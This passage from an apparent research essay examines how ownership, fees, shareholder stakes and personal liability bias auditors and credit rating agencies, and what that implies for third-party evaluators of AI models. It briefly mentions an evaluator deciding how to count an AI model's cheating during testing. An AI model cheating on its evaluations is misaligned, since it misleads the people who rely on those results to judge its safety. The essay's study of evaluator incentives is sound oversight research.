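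Laboratory experiments can change one rule at a time. In a typical experiment, some participants play managers who sell assets, others play investors who buy them, and others play auditors who check what the managers say the assets are worth. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, moved the power to hire and fire auditors from managers to investors. Auditors then violated independence significantly less often, and the market as a whole created more value.

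In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Hurley, Mayhew and Obermire (2019) had an independent third party hire the auditors and told the auditors that they worked on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose even when the third party picked auditors at random, and it rose further when accurate auditors had a better chance of being picked. This supports the tentative evidence from Gujarat that rewarding accuracy has a separate benefit.

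The evidence on other conflicts of interest is less clear. American regulators worried that auditors who also sell consulting would get used to pleasing clients. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Audit Quality* (Kowaleski, 2018) tested this with an analysis planned in advance and found no difference in average audit quality. An unplanned analysis suggested that auditors who sold consulting cooperated more with managers, which raised quality when managers wanted a good audit and lowered it when they didn't.

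These experiments mostly treat bias as a choice. In Gujarat it clearly was one, since auditors reported measurements they had never taken. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, argue that much professional bias is unconscious. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which the rules had no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the rest read that an outside investor had. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor. No money depended on their answers. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

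In a second experiment, 112 members of the public worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each. After advising their clients, the agents estimated the company's value, and only the experimenter saw their estimates. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to an expert panel's estimate of $14m. The average estimate was $17.6m among sellers' agents and $9.8m among buyers' agents. Bias made the agents less likely to earn the bonus, so they probably believed their estimates, although some may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier advice.

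The way agents were paid is the closest these experiments come to testing ownership. Some agents received a fixed fee, like a salaried employee with no stake in the business. Others depended on the client for future work, as the owner of an audit firm does. Moore and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' private estimates. If this is right, having no owner wouldn't protect a nonprofit evaluator from coming to see things the developer's way. But the experiment had only 56 agents, divided among three pay schemes and two sides. With about nine agents in each combination, it could easily have missed a real difference.

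A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a fixed fee and found a similar bias. The agents knew their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $1.1m, but their estimates were $2.4m above the experts'. Fines and lawsuits may do little about a bias that people can't fully see in themselves, which is a reason to change whom an evaluator works for as well as what it stands to gain.

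No published experiment appears to have randomised ownership itself. A field experiment would be hard because few firms would let researchers assign their owners at random. A laboratory experiment looks feasible. Experimenters could keep the hiring rule fixed and vary whether one auditor keeps the whole surplus, ten auditors share it, or nobody may withdraw it.

### Back-checking a judgement

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because a chimney emits a definite amount of pollution. The amount varies from day to day, but if auditors are honest, these differences should roughly cancel out over hundreds of readings. Much of an AI evaluation consists of judgements, such as METR's choice of how to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, and these may have no true value to compare with.

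Moore and colleagues faced this difficulty with their fictional company, which had no real price. Their $14m figure came from eight professors of accounting and finance. A panel could likewise estimate AI risk, but paying evaluators to match its estimate would reward them for guessing what the panel thinks. If the panel underestimated some danger, an evaluator who saw the danger would lose money by reporting it.

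Simply adding a second evaluator may not help much either. The European Commission has suggested that companies use joint audits to make auditors more sceptical, but Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander note in *Who's Watching?* that studies of past audits have not found that they improve quality.

Researchers could instead look for suspicious patterns, such as many AI models rated just below the level of risk that would require extra safeguards. But such a cluster can have innocent explanations. In Gujarat, plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit where most plants could meet it. Duflo and colleagues needed back-checks to rule these out. They had over 500 pairs of readings just from plants audited on the old terms, far more than the number of major models AI developers release.

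Some parts of an AI evaluation have a right answer. A second tester with the same access can rerun a sample of tests, confirm that the evaluator used the computing budget it reported, and check that failures in the logs appear in the report. These checks would catch an evaluator that reported tests it never ran, the equivalent of an auditor who never visited the plant. They would help much less against an evaluator that ran every test properly and then called a serious risk "moderate". The Italian reform is the more relevant precedent for that kind of softening, because municipal auditors' work also involves a lot of judgement, and the reform helped by taking the choice of auditor away from the mayor.

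## Credit rating agencies before and after a change of owner or payer

Researchers can't easily assign owners to auditors at random, but they can study companies that change owners, and credit rating agencies are a well-documented example. An agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A company that raises money by selling bonds (the issuer) hires the agency and pays its fee, and investors rely on the rating. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch do at least 95% of this business for corporate bonds, according to Penn State.

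An AI evaluator is in a similar position when the developer hires it and outsiders rely on the result, but rating agencies are easier to study. Moody's and S&P both rate most American corporate bonds, so when one changes its owner or its source of income, researchers can compare its ratings with the other's. Bonds also either default or get repaid, which eventually gives some indication of whose ratings were right.

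### Charging the issuer

Agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. Once S&P charged them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

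The average rise in S&P's ratings was about a fifth of a category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P became more generous only towards bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in its methods would probably have raised its other ratings too. The publisher McGraw-Hill owned S&P throughout, so a change of owner can't explain the rise.

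Higher ratings may still be honest. An issuer that pays an agency may also tell it more, and S&P might have been too cautious when it knew less. After agencies switched to charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that charged investors, which is evidence against the view that the fees simply corrupted them. But better information doesn't easily explain why ratings rose only where S&P had most to gain, although large issuers may also have had more information to share.

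Comparisons between agencies with different payers are less conclusive. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's was slower to identify default risk, even after the study allowed for Moody's reluctance to change ratings often, and Rapid Ratings was better at ranking borrowers by risk. But the two agencies differ in much more than who pays them. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors, and found that neither payment model produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

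Investors don't always want strict ratings either. A bank that can hold less capital against highly rated loans may prefer a generous rating to an accurate one. Similarly, a company that needs to show its board that someone has tested an AI model could prefer a generous evaluation. Charging the readers of an evaluation therefore wouldn't necessarily make it more honest.

Fees for other work can also affect ratings. *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) studied Indian agencies that sold other services to some of the issuers they rated. They rated these customers higher than agencies that sold them no other services did, and the customers defaulted more often. Both differences grew with the amount paid. The defaults suggest that the higher ratings were wrong, so this is stronger evidence against selling extra services than Kowaleski's laboratory experiment,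 which found no average effect on audit quality.

### Shopping for a lenient rating

An issuer can get a flattering rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency's rating is equally likely to be one step too low, correct or one step too high. With one agency, the errors average out to zero. If the issuer asks two agencies and publishes only the better rating, the published rating is on average 0.44 steps too high. With three agencies, the average is 0.67.

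*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which agencies can understate risk to win business and some investors take ratings at face value. Competition can do harm in this market because each new agency gives issuers another chance to find a good rating. In an earlier version of the model, agencies inflate ratings more when many investors are trusting or when an agency expects to lose little from a damaged reputation, and both conditions may hold in a boom.

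Issuers gain from shopping for ratings only if agencies disagree, and agencies disagree more about complex products. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) argue in *Rating-Shopping* that this explains why ratings of complex financial products became too generous. Issuers who can shop may even prefer a more complex product, because it gives them a wider range of ratings to choose from.

In the model in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015), an issuer can hide a bad rating only if investors don't know which agencies it approached. If they know a rating exists, the issuer has to publish it, because they would otherwise assume the worst. Investors who suspect hidden ratings can discount the published ones, but they still lose information and make worse decisions.

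Real issuers seem to behave this way. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* estimates how generous each agency tends to be towards each issuer, and finds that new bonds are more likely to carry ratings from the agencies that are more generous to their issuer. The pattern is strongest for bonds with a single rating. Issuers also often delay a less favourable rating until they have sold the bond. Bonds with inflated ratings are more likely to default, though buyers partly protect themselves by demanding higher interest.

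AI developers could shop for favorable evaluators much more effectively than bond issuers shop for favorable ratings, because honest evaluators can disagree as widely as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol did. An evaluator's ownership form offers little protection against this, since a sincerely lenient nonprofit would be as useful to a developer as a for-profit evaluator willing to distort its findings.

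Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as Fitch became a serious rival, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and worse at predicting default. Competition may not explain all of this, because Fitch may have grown most in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons.

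Which competitor gains ground may also matter. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did. More AI evaluators would therefore give developers more choice, but their effect on honesty would not be predictable.

### Moody's gets its own share price

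Moody's changed owners without changing who paid it. The business information company Dun & Bradstreet bought it in 1962 and, on 4 October 2000, spun it off as a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, former employees told a government inquiry that the listing had ruined the company's culture. One of them, Eric Kolchinsky, said that Moody's went from resembling a university department to valuing "revenues at all costs". Its chief executive, Raymond McDaniel, said he had seen no particular difference.

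*Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2013) tested the employees' claim with 8,505 new corporate bonds that both Moody's and S&P had rated. It compared bonds issued from 1995 to 1999 with those issued from 2001 to 2005. It also examined a smaller sample of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many debts together and sell them in layers. An agency is more lenient when it rates more of a CDO AAA.

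| Moody's compared with S&P | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new corporate bonds | 0.30 notches stricter | 0.29 notches more lenient |
| Share of each CDO rated AAA | 2.3 percentage points lower | 2.6 percentage points higher |

A notch is one step on a 21-step scale, such as from A2 to A1. The 0.59-notch swing in bond ratings was worth about 0.13 percentage points of interest, or $260,000 a year on an average bond. The swing came from Moody's ratings, since S&P's didn't change significantly. The CDO result is weaker, because only 39 of the 308 deals date from before the listing.

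After its listing, Moody's became most lenient towards the clients it had most reason to please, including large issuers and companies that sold many CDOs and similar products. Its more generous ratings don't seem to have reflected better information. Before the listing, when Moody's rated a bond higher than S&P did, the issuer tended to have a lower risk of default, as estimated from its debts and the value and volatility of its shares. This relationship weakened significantly afterwards.

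Kedia and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. The swing appears in industries where Fitch gained little market share, and in a comparison of only 1999 and 2001. After the listing, Moody's was run by people who had already been senior managers before it. Dun & Bradstreet had already spun off several other businesses under pressure from investors to become more focused, so a change in the ratings business probably wasn't why it listed Moody's.

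So something about the listing probably made Moody's more lenient. But investors owned Moody's both before and after, because Dun & Bradstreet was itself a listed company. It gave the new shares to its existing shareholders, so the same people owned Moody's on the first day of the listing as on the day before. S&P, the stricter agency after 2000, belonged to another listed company. The study therefore compares an agency that has its own share price with a division of a larger listed company, and provides little evidence about the effect of investor ownership itself.

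A separate share price can still change managers' incentives. Once Moody's had its own shares, their price depended on its results alone, not on those of a parent's other businesses as well. Its chief executive's holding rose from about 178,000 shares in December 2000 to 396,000 two years later. This increased his share of whatever the company gained by pleasing a client, which is *s* in the earlier inequality.

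A higher *s* should also have made him more careful with the company's reputation. Kedia and colleagues suggest that revenue had the stronger influence because it is easier to measure. Investors see it every quarter, but it can take years to learn whether a rating was right. Regulation may also have weakened the incentive to be careful. American insurers had to hold capital worth 4.6% of their BB-rated bonds but only 0.4% of those rated A or above, so issuers needed good ratings whether or not anyone believed them.

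The other difficulty is the boom in structured finance, which packages debts into products such as CDOs. Sales of these products rose from $142bn in 1995 to $1,605bn in 2005. According to a summary in the Review of Finance, agencies were most optimistic about the types of product that earned them the most, and in 2005 structured finance brought in 2.5 times as much as corporate bonds. Comparing Moody's with S&P removes the effect of the boom only if it affected both agencies equally. Moody's might have responded more strongly for reasons of its own, such as the rise of Brian Clarkson, a manager who reportedly quadrupled Moody's share of one mortgage market by replacing most of the analysts.

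Even with data on thousands of bonds, it is impossible to be sure that the listing made Moody's more lenient, because there was only one listing. Kedia and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed something else that affected Moody's more than S&P. But Moody's had already become about half a notch more lenient by 2001, well before the boom peaked, which supports their case. The most reasonable reading is that the listing and the boom reinforced each other, because the listing gave managers more reason to pursue revenue when much more of it was available.

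Remaining a division didn't keep S&P honest either. Its executives discussed loosening their criteria to win business, and in 2013 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that it had ignored its own standards when rating mortgage bonds. But commercial pressure may not explain all the bad ratings, and some may have been the result of poor work. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that ratings shopping inflates ratings but argues that S&P also kept ratings inflated between 2007 and 2009, when it had no commercial reason to do so.

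Among AI evaluators, the Moody's case is most relevant to venture-backed firms. They have no daily share price, but their investors, like Moody's shareholders, want fast growth and can measure revenue more easily than honesty. A large company that owns an evaluator as a minor division might put less pressure on it, although S&P's record makes this a weak safeguard.

### When an agency's owners invest in the companies it rates

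After the listing, Moody's also had large shareholders that held shares in many companies it rated. From 2001 to 2010, the investment company Berkshire Hathaway owned an average of 16.4% of Moody's, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors owned 6.9%. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, asked whether Moody's gave special treatment to companies in which these two shareholders had invested.

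Of the 9,550 new bonds in the sample, 927 came from companies that made up a significant part of the portfolio of Berkshire or Davis, both shareholders in Moody's. Relative to S&P, Moody's rated these bonds 0.47 notches higher than other bonds, after adjusting for differences between the issuers. The advantage was larger for Berkshire's companies (0.59 notches) than for Davis's (0.45), as we would expect if Moody's favored its larger shareholder more. When both agencies made the same downgrade, Moody's also lagged S&P by an extra 71 days if the company was in one of these portfolios.

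The researchers tested whether Berkshire and Davis were just good at picking safe companies, and Moody's noticed this before S&P did. They looked at companies in which the two had invested both before and after the listing. Moody's hadn't favoured these companies before 2000 but did once Berkshire and Davis had become its established shareholders. The researchers found no sign that its favourable ratings were better informed, but they couldn't run the most direct test because none of the favoured new bonds defaulted within two years.

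Nobody has shown how the shareholders' interests affected the ratings. Warren Buffett, who ran Berkshire, testified that he didn't know how Moody's assigned ratings, and one of the researchers points out that they can't subpoena emails (Fisher 2014). But analysts could have guessed what would please their superiors without being given an order, since large shareholdings are public. Berkshire gained little from any one bond, because the higher rating saved the issuer about $400,000 a year and Berkshire owned only part of the issuer.

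Moody's didn't always protect Berkshire, its largest shareholder. It took away Berkshire's top rating in April 2009 (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). But other agencies already had Berkshire under review, and one very visible downgrade doesn't rule out favouritism in hundreds of less visible cases. A more recent analysis, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, estimated how Moody's would have rated companies connected to Berkshire if Moody's had not become a listed company, and also found that Moody's inflated their ratings. This supports the original result, but it concerns the same agency and the same shareholder.

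Goldman Sachs was a large, stable shareholder in S&P's parent company for three quarters. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (2017), the published version of the research, reports weak evidence that S&P gave relatively favourable ratings to companies in which Goldman had invested. If the effect is real, putting a parent company between the shareholder and the agency doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

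This is better evidence of an ownership effect than the change in Moody's average ratings, because it compares companies rated by the same agency in the same years. A boom or a new pay scheme could explain the result only if it affected the companies in these two portfolios differently. The conflict of interest also doesn't depend on fees. In the earlier example, a sole owner loses $2m by softening a report when the client can't choose its evaluator. Suppose the owner also has a $500m stake in the developer, and an honest report would reduce the stake's value by 1%. Softening the report would protect $5m, which is more than the $2m loss. Random assignment and payment from a central pool, which worked well in Gujarat, would leave this incentive in place.

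None of these studies compares an investor-owned agency with a nonprofit or a cooperative, so they can't show that either would have rated bonds more honestly. A nonprofit has no shareholders whose investments it might want to protect, but its donors may have investments, including stakes in AI developers. Members of a cooperative might own shares in the companies they evaluate. Kedia and colleagues mention the Bertelsmann Foundation's proposal for an international nonprofit rating agency. If it rated the same bonds as Moody's and S&P, researchers could compare their ratings directly.

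## Professional partnerships and outside investors in audit firms

Auditors of company accounts, like credit rating agencies, take their fees from the companies they examine. But most large audit firms have traditionally belonged to their own senior professionals rather than outside shareholders. After an accountant has spent about ten years at the firm, the partners may invite them to join the partnership. New partners contribute capital, often borrowed, and get a vote and a share of each year's profit. When partners retire, the firm or the younger partners buy their stake, which they can't sell to outsiders.

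In the oldest kind of partnership, partners are also personally liable for the firm's debts. If a court orders the firm to pay more than it has for a bad audit, creditors can take the partners' houses and savings, even those of partners who had nothing to do with the audit.

### Why partners might protect quality

*Profit Sharing and the Role of Professional Partnerships* (Levin and Tadelis, 2004) explains the partnership form by how partners hire. A company gains from hiring anyone who brings in more than they cost, while partners who share profits equally gain only if a new partner brings in more than the existing partners' average.

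Suppose that ten partners bring in $500,000 each, and a less able candidate would bring in $300,000 and accept a salary of $200,000. A company with the same ten people would hire the candidate and make another $100,000. The partners would refuse to admit the candidate as an equal, because each partner's income would fall from $500,000 to about $482,000.

This choosiness is wasteful when clients can judge the work, because they could pay less for weaker professionals. When clients can't judge it, a company can hire weaker professionals and keep charging the same fees for a while. Clients who understand this will trust a partnership more. Levin and Tadelis think this is why partnerships are common in law, accounting and medicine but scarce outside professional services.

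The theory is about ability, so in DeAngelo's terms it gives a reason to expect that a partnership will find more problems, but not that it will report more of the problems it finds. An able partner can keep quiet about a problem as easily as a mediocre one. Even the effect on ability may be modest, because salaried staff do most of the work in a large audit firm, and partners profit from cheap staff just as a company does.

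Morrison and Wilhelm argue in *Partnership firms, reputation and human capital* that older partners have a reason to train juniors well because they need skilled juniors to buy their stakes. Clients can't see inside a partnership, so what they will pay depends on its reputation. Partners have to stay until clients find out how skilled they are, so an unskilled junior won't want to buy a stake they would still own when the firm's reputation fell.

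Morrison and Wilhelm were explaining training, but their argument also applies to an owner who plans to sell before anyone exposes a softened report. Partners sell their shares to the people who did the work and who may know what the firm left out, whereas an investor sells to outsiders. A junior who knows about an omitted finding should pay less for a share, because the firm may have to answer for the omission, unless the junior also expects to retire before it comes out.

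American investment banks were also once partnerships. In 1970 the New York Stock Exchange relaxed the rules that stopped its member firms from selling shares to the public. The banks then went public in waves, and Goldman Sachs, in 1999, was the last of the largest to do so. *The Demise of Investment Banking Partnerships* (Morrison and Wilhelm, 2008) attributes this change to technology that made bankers' personal skills less important, which weakened the case for partnership, a form of ownership that encourages training. The same may happen in AI evaluation. It still depends heavily on the judgement of experienced people, but if software comes to design and run most of the tests, evaluators will need large computing budgets more than they need apprentices, and a few partners may struggle to fund those budgets.

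### Whose savings are at risk

Researchers have tested personal liability more thoroughly than any other feature of partnerships. They can rarely see what an auditor knew, so they often count modified opinions, in which the auditor qualifies its approval of the accounts or adds a warning. In a going-concern opinion, for example, the auditor warns that the company may not survive the next year. Companies dislike modified opinions, so an auditor that issues few of them may be lenient with its clients, although it may also just have healthier clients.

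Three legal forms matter here, and they differ in whose personal wealth a lawsuit can reach once the firm's own money runs out:

| Legal form | Partner responsible for the bad audit | Other partners |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited partnership | exposed | exposed |
| Limited liability partnership (LLP) | exposed | protected |
| Limited liability company | protected | protected |

In the early 2000s, Chinese audit firms could be unlimited partnerships or limited liability companies. *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism* (Firth, Mo and Wong, 2011) examined 5,007 audits of listed Chinese companies from 2000 to 2004 and found that the partnerships were more likely to issue modified opinions. The difference came from companies in financial distress, where an auditor has most to warn about. There was no significant difference for other companies, so the partners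 don't seem to have been adding warnings indiscriminately to protect themselves. Audit firms also issued fewer modified opinions after they switched to limited liability, which makes it less likely that partnerships had simply attracted stricter people.

*Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010) covers the same years and finds that fraud was more common among the clients of limited liability firms. This is weaker evidence about the auditors, because partnerships audited only 10 to 15% of listed companies and a company planning a fraud might well avoid an auditor with a lot to lose.

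From 2010, the Chinese government made audit firms convert from limited liability companies into a form of LLP, which put negligent partners' personal wealth at risk. *Legal liability, government intervention, and auditor behavior* (He, Pan and Tian, 2017) found that after converting, auditors issued more modified and going-concern opinions, let clients manipulate their earnings less, and charged more. Clients' share prices rose in response, which suggests that investors expected better audits. The effects were larger for local audit firms and for clients that local governments controlled, where auditors had probably been under the most pressure to be lenient.

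The government imposed this change, so the results don't just reflect firms that already wanted to be stricter. The change is also unusually good evidence on whether ownership or liability matters more, because accountants owned these firms both before and after it. Afterward, they had more to lose from a bad audit, and they reported more problems. The Ministry of Finance has since issued further rules to turn the remaining limited liability firms into partnerships.

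British auditors lobbied for protection from liability as open legal claims against the six largest firms rose from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. Since 2001, British law has let audit firms become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets from the threat of liability*, followed 95 firms from 1999 to 2008, of which 38 became LLPs and 57 kept unlimited liability. They compared changes in the two groups across 392,987 audits. The firms that became LLPs did not issue significantly fewer modified opinions, and their clients' accounts showed no more signs of manipulated earnings.

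Fees and client numbers didn't fall significantly either, and Lennox and Li infer that clients saw no decline in quality. That inference is shaky, because a client who likes lenient audits wouldn't leave an auditor for becoming more lenient. However, the share of the firms' fees that came from listed companies, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, rose by 2.7 percentage points. So partners with less to lose took on riskier clients, even if they didn't audit them any less strictly.

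The table suggests a way to reconcile the Chinese and British results, which seem to conflict. Moving into a limited liability company protected all of a Chinese partner's personal wealth, while moving into an LLP protected a British partner only from colleagues' mistakes, and they could still lose their house over their own. So *L* in the earlier inequality, the amount a decision-maker would have to pay personally, fell to zero in China but hardly changed in Britain for the partner who signed the audit.

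Lennox and Li offer this explanation themselves, but they also suggest that personal liability may matter less in Britain because its courts and regulators are stronger. China's later conversion fits the first explanation well, because reports became stricter even though only the negligent partner was exposed to personal liability. It can't rule out the second, because it also took place in China.

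The British result may also reflect two effects that cancelled out. Partners in an LLP have less reason to check each other's work, but more reason to take care over their own, because a colleague's carelessness can no longer ruin a partner who has been careful. Fewer than 3% of the audits in the sample were of listed companies, and the rest were of private companies, whose accounts have far fewer outside readers than an evaluation of a major AI model.

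Audit Reform Lab's *Reward for failure* is more critical of LLPs, and links the legal form to both record partner pay and poor audits at large British firms. It cites a finding that 29% of audits needed improvement. But poor audits at LLPs don't show that the same partners would have done better with unlimited liability, and Lennox and Li's comparison gives little reason to think they would have.

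### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was a limited liability partnership and one of the world's five largest audit firms when its client Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had kept large debts off its books and overstated several years of profits, and Andersen had approved the accounts.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $52m, $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting and other work. This was a large fee for one client but well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was about $9.3bn in 2001. By DeAngelo's reasoning, Andersen should have been strict with Enron, because it had thousands of other clients to lose.

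The partners in Houston had different interests. David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, built much of his career on the account. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an internal email that congressional investigators later released, they talked about fees that might reach $100m a year and decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron work.

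Andersen staff destroyed documents as an investigation approached, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

The earlier inequality can't describe Duncan's position, because it gives each partner the same share of everything the firm gains or loses. Suppose that a harsh report adds a 15% chance of losing a client worth $10m. Softening it then saves the firm an expected $1.5m but, as before, carries an expected cost of $2m from exposure. A partner who gets a tenth of everything would be $50,000 worse off. Now suppose that the firm rewards this partner with 30% of whatever the client brings in, while they still bear only a tenth of the damage from exposure:

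| Partner's pay | Expected gain from keeping the client | Expected loss from exposure | Net, before liability and conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of all profits | $150,000 | $200,000 | −$50,000 |
| 30% of this client's value | $450,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The partners still own the firm and, as a group, still lose from the softened report, but the partner who writes it now gains. Small shares keep reports honest only if a partner's share of the income from a client is as small as their share of the firm. *Investment Bank Governance and Client Relationships* (Wilhelm, Chen and colleagues) describes a related difficulty in investment banks, where growing complexity makes it harder to align individual bankers' interests with the bank's.

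Andersen's original consulting arm had broken away in 2000 and become Accenture, which is now an AI evaluator and a listed company rather than a partnership. The remaining partners were building a new consulting business. Its fees, which many critics blamed, must have made Enron harder to refuse, but even without them the Houston partners would have had a $25m audit to protect. It is also unclear whether the Houston partners knowingly approved false accounts. They may have talked themselves into their client's view, as the auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiments seem to have done with far less at stake.

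Andersen's collapse shows that a partnership can fail badly even when exposure would destroy the firm and the responsible partner's own wealth is at risk. It isn't evidence that partnerships are worse than investor-owned firms, because Andersen's main rivals also belonged to their professionals.

### Private equity buys in

Private equity firms buy companies with money they raise from investors and generally aim to sell them within three to six years. Since 2021 they have been buying into American accounting firms. *Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?* (Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl, 2024) lists seven deals up to March 2024, including controlling stakes in EisnerAmper, Citrin Cooperman, Baker Tilly and Grant Thornton. By the end of September 2026, private equity owned stakes in 46 firms that audit listed companies or other organisations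 of public importance, according to the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) web page *Audit Quality*.

The investors can't buy the audit business outright because state laws require licensed accountants to own between half and all of it, as WSJ's *Private Equity Has Closer Ties to Companies' Auditors Than Ever Before* (2024) explains. So the firm splits in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the tax and consulting work moves to a new company in which the investors buy a stake. The new company typically provides the audit practice with staff and other resources under a service agreement.

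The auditors still officially work in a firm they own, but the partners also own part of the new company, and the two businesses share a brand. Borysoff and colleagues think the investors could influence audits if the separation is mostly a legal formality. For example, a service agreement that provides too few staff would affect every audit, even if no one interfered in a particular one.

The partners may also come to care a great deal about the next sale. CFO Brew's *Accounting Enters Its Private Equity Flip Era* (2026) reports that New Mountain Capital sold its stake in Citrin Cooperman to Blackstone for about 15 times annual earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation), compared with the 11 times it had paid. That increase would have made the business worth 36% more even if its earnings hadn't grown. Partners in a traditional firm can't expect such a gain, and the juniors who buy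 their stakes know the firm much better than Blackstone could.

IFAC points out that the split usually protects investors from legal claims over bad audits, which "may make audit quality seem less important" to them. The investors share in the profits of the combined business but have no *L*. But IFAC also notes that investors know a firm's value depends on its reputation, and that they can pay for technology that partners couldn't afford.

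Regulators also worry about independence. A private equity firm owns many companies, and an accounting firm it has invested in might audit one of them or a competitor. Moody's had the same conflict with Berkshire Hathaway. Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Investment Wave Ignites US Audit Board Scrutiny* (2024) reports that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed American companies, announced a review of these deals in September 2024. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, published draft ethics rules for split firms in December 2025. Winston & Strawn's *AICPA Proposes Significant Changes to Ethics Rules Governing Private Equity Investments in Accounting Firms* (2026) calls them the most significant regulatory development for such firms since 2000.

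Allan Koltin, a consultant who has advised on several of the deals, told Treasury Today that he knew of no independence violation caused by an owner's influence since firms began using the split structure in the mid-1990s. This is somewhat reassuring, but Koltin has an interest in the deals, and an auditor can go easy on a client without breaking independence rules.

No published study appears to have measured audit quality after a private equity purchase. Borysoff and colleagues have proposed one that would compare clients of the purchased firms with clients of other firms, before and after each deal. They plan to look for signs of manipulated earnings, because corrections to published accounts, which are better evidence of a bad audit, take too long to appear. They would also use clients of RSM as a comparison, because RSM sold its wealth management business to private equity and its partners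 kept no stake in it. If audits got worse only where partners kept a stake, the partners' incentives would be the likely cause.

*Financializing the Professions* (Abramova and Barrios, 2025) reports results from more than 3,600 deals between 1999 and 2024, but on outcomes other than honest reporting. After private equity invested, accounting firms grew faster, and fees for auditing employee benefit plans rose. Higher fees might pay for better audits, or they might mean that clients had fewer firms to choose from.

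Researchers could also compare PCAOB inspection results before and after each deal, but it is unclear how far to trust those results. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results for 2025* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports a marked improvement at the four largest firms, but *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions whether their audits have improved that much. The inspections also test competence more than candour, because inspectors mainly check whether auditors gathered enough evidence for their opinions.

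### What the word "partnership" leaves out

Arthur Andersen, the audit half of Grant Thornton and a British partnership with unlimited liability all belonged to their accountants, but the people who signed their audits had very different things to gain and lose. A firm's ownership is less useful for predicting whether a partner will soften a report than what the partner would personally have to pay if the audit failed, how much of their work comes from the client, and whether their pay depends on that client's fees.

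Personal liability has the best evidence behind it, but it would be hard to reproduce in AI evaluation. Investors can sue an auditor, and detailed accounting standards help courts decide whether the auditor was negligent. But a business that relied on a lenient evaluation of an AI model would have trouble showing what a competent evaluator should have found. Until such a suit can succeed, *L* is close to zero under every legal form, and even the partners in an unlimited partnership would risk little. Requiring a named partner to sign each report would at least put that person's reputation at stake.

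Dependence on one client would be a worse problem for AI evaluators than for auditors. Andersen had thousands of clients and still let one of them dominate a group of partners. An AI evaluator may have only three or four developers to work for, so the partner in charge of any one of them would be in something like Duncan's position. The old law firms that divided their profits by age partly avoided this problem, because a partner who lost a client lost no more than anyone else of the same age. But partnerships and investor-owned evaluators could each choose whether to pay people this way.

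Beyond these features, a partnership mainly adds a restriction on who can buy a stake. Selling only to colleagues keeps out investors who want a quick sale and ensures that the owners know how the work was done. Nobody has tested whether this makes reports more honest, and the restriction can be lifted or avoided. Investment bankers sold shares in their firms to the public once the stock exchange allowed it, and accountants who couldn't sell their audit practices found a way to sell the rest of their business.

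## Worker cooperatives and employee-owned firms

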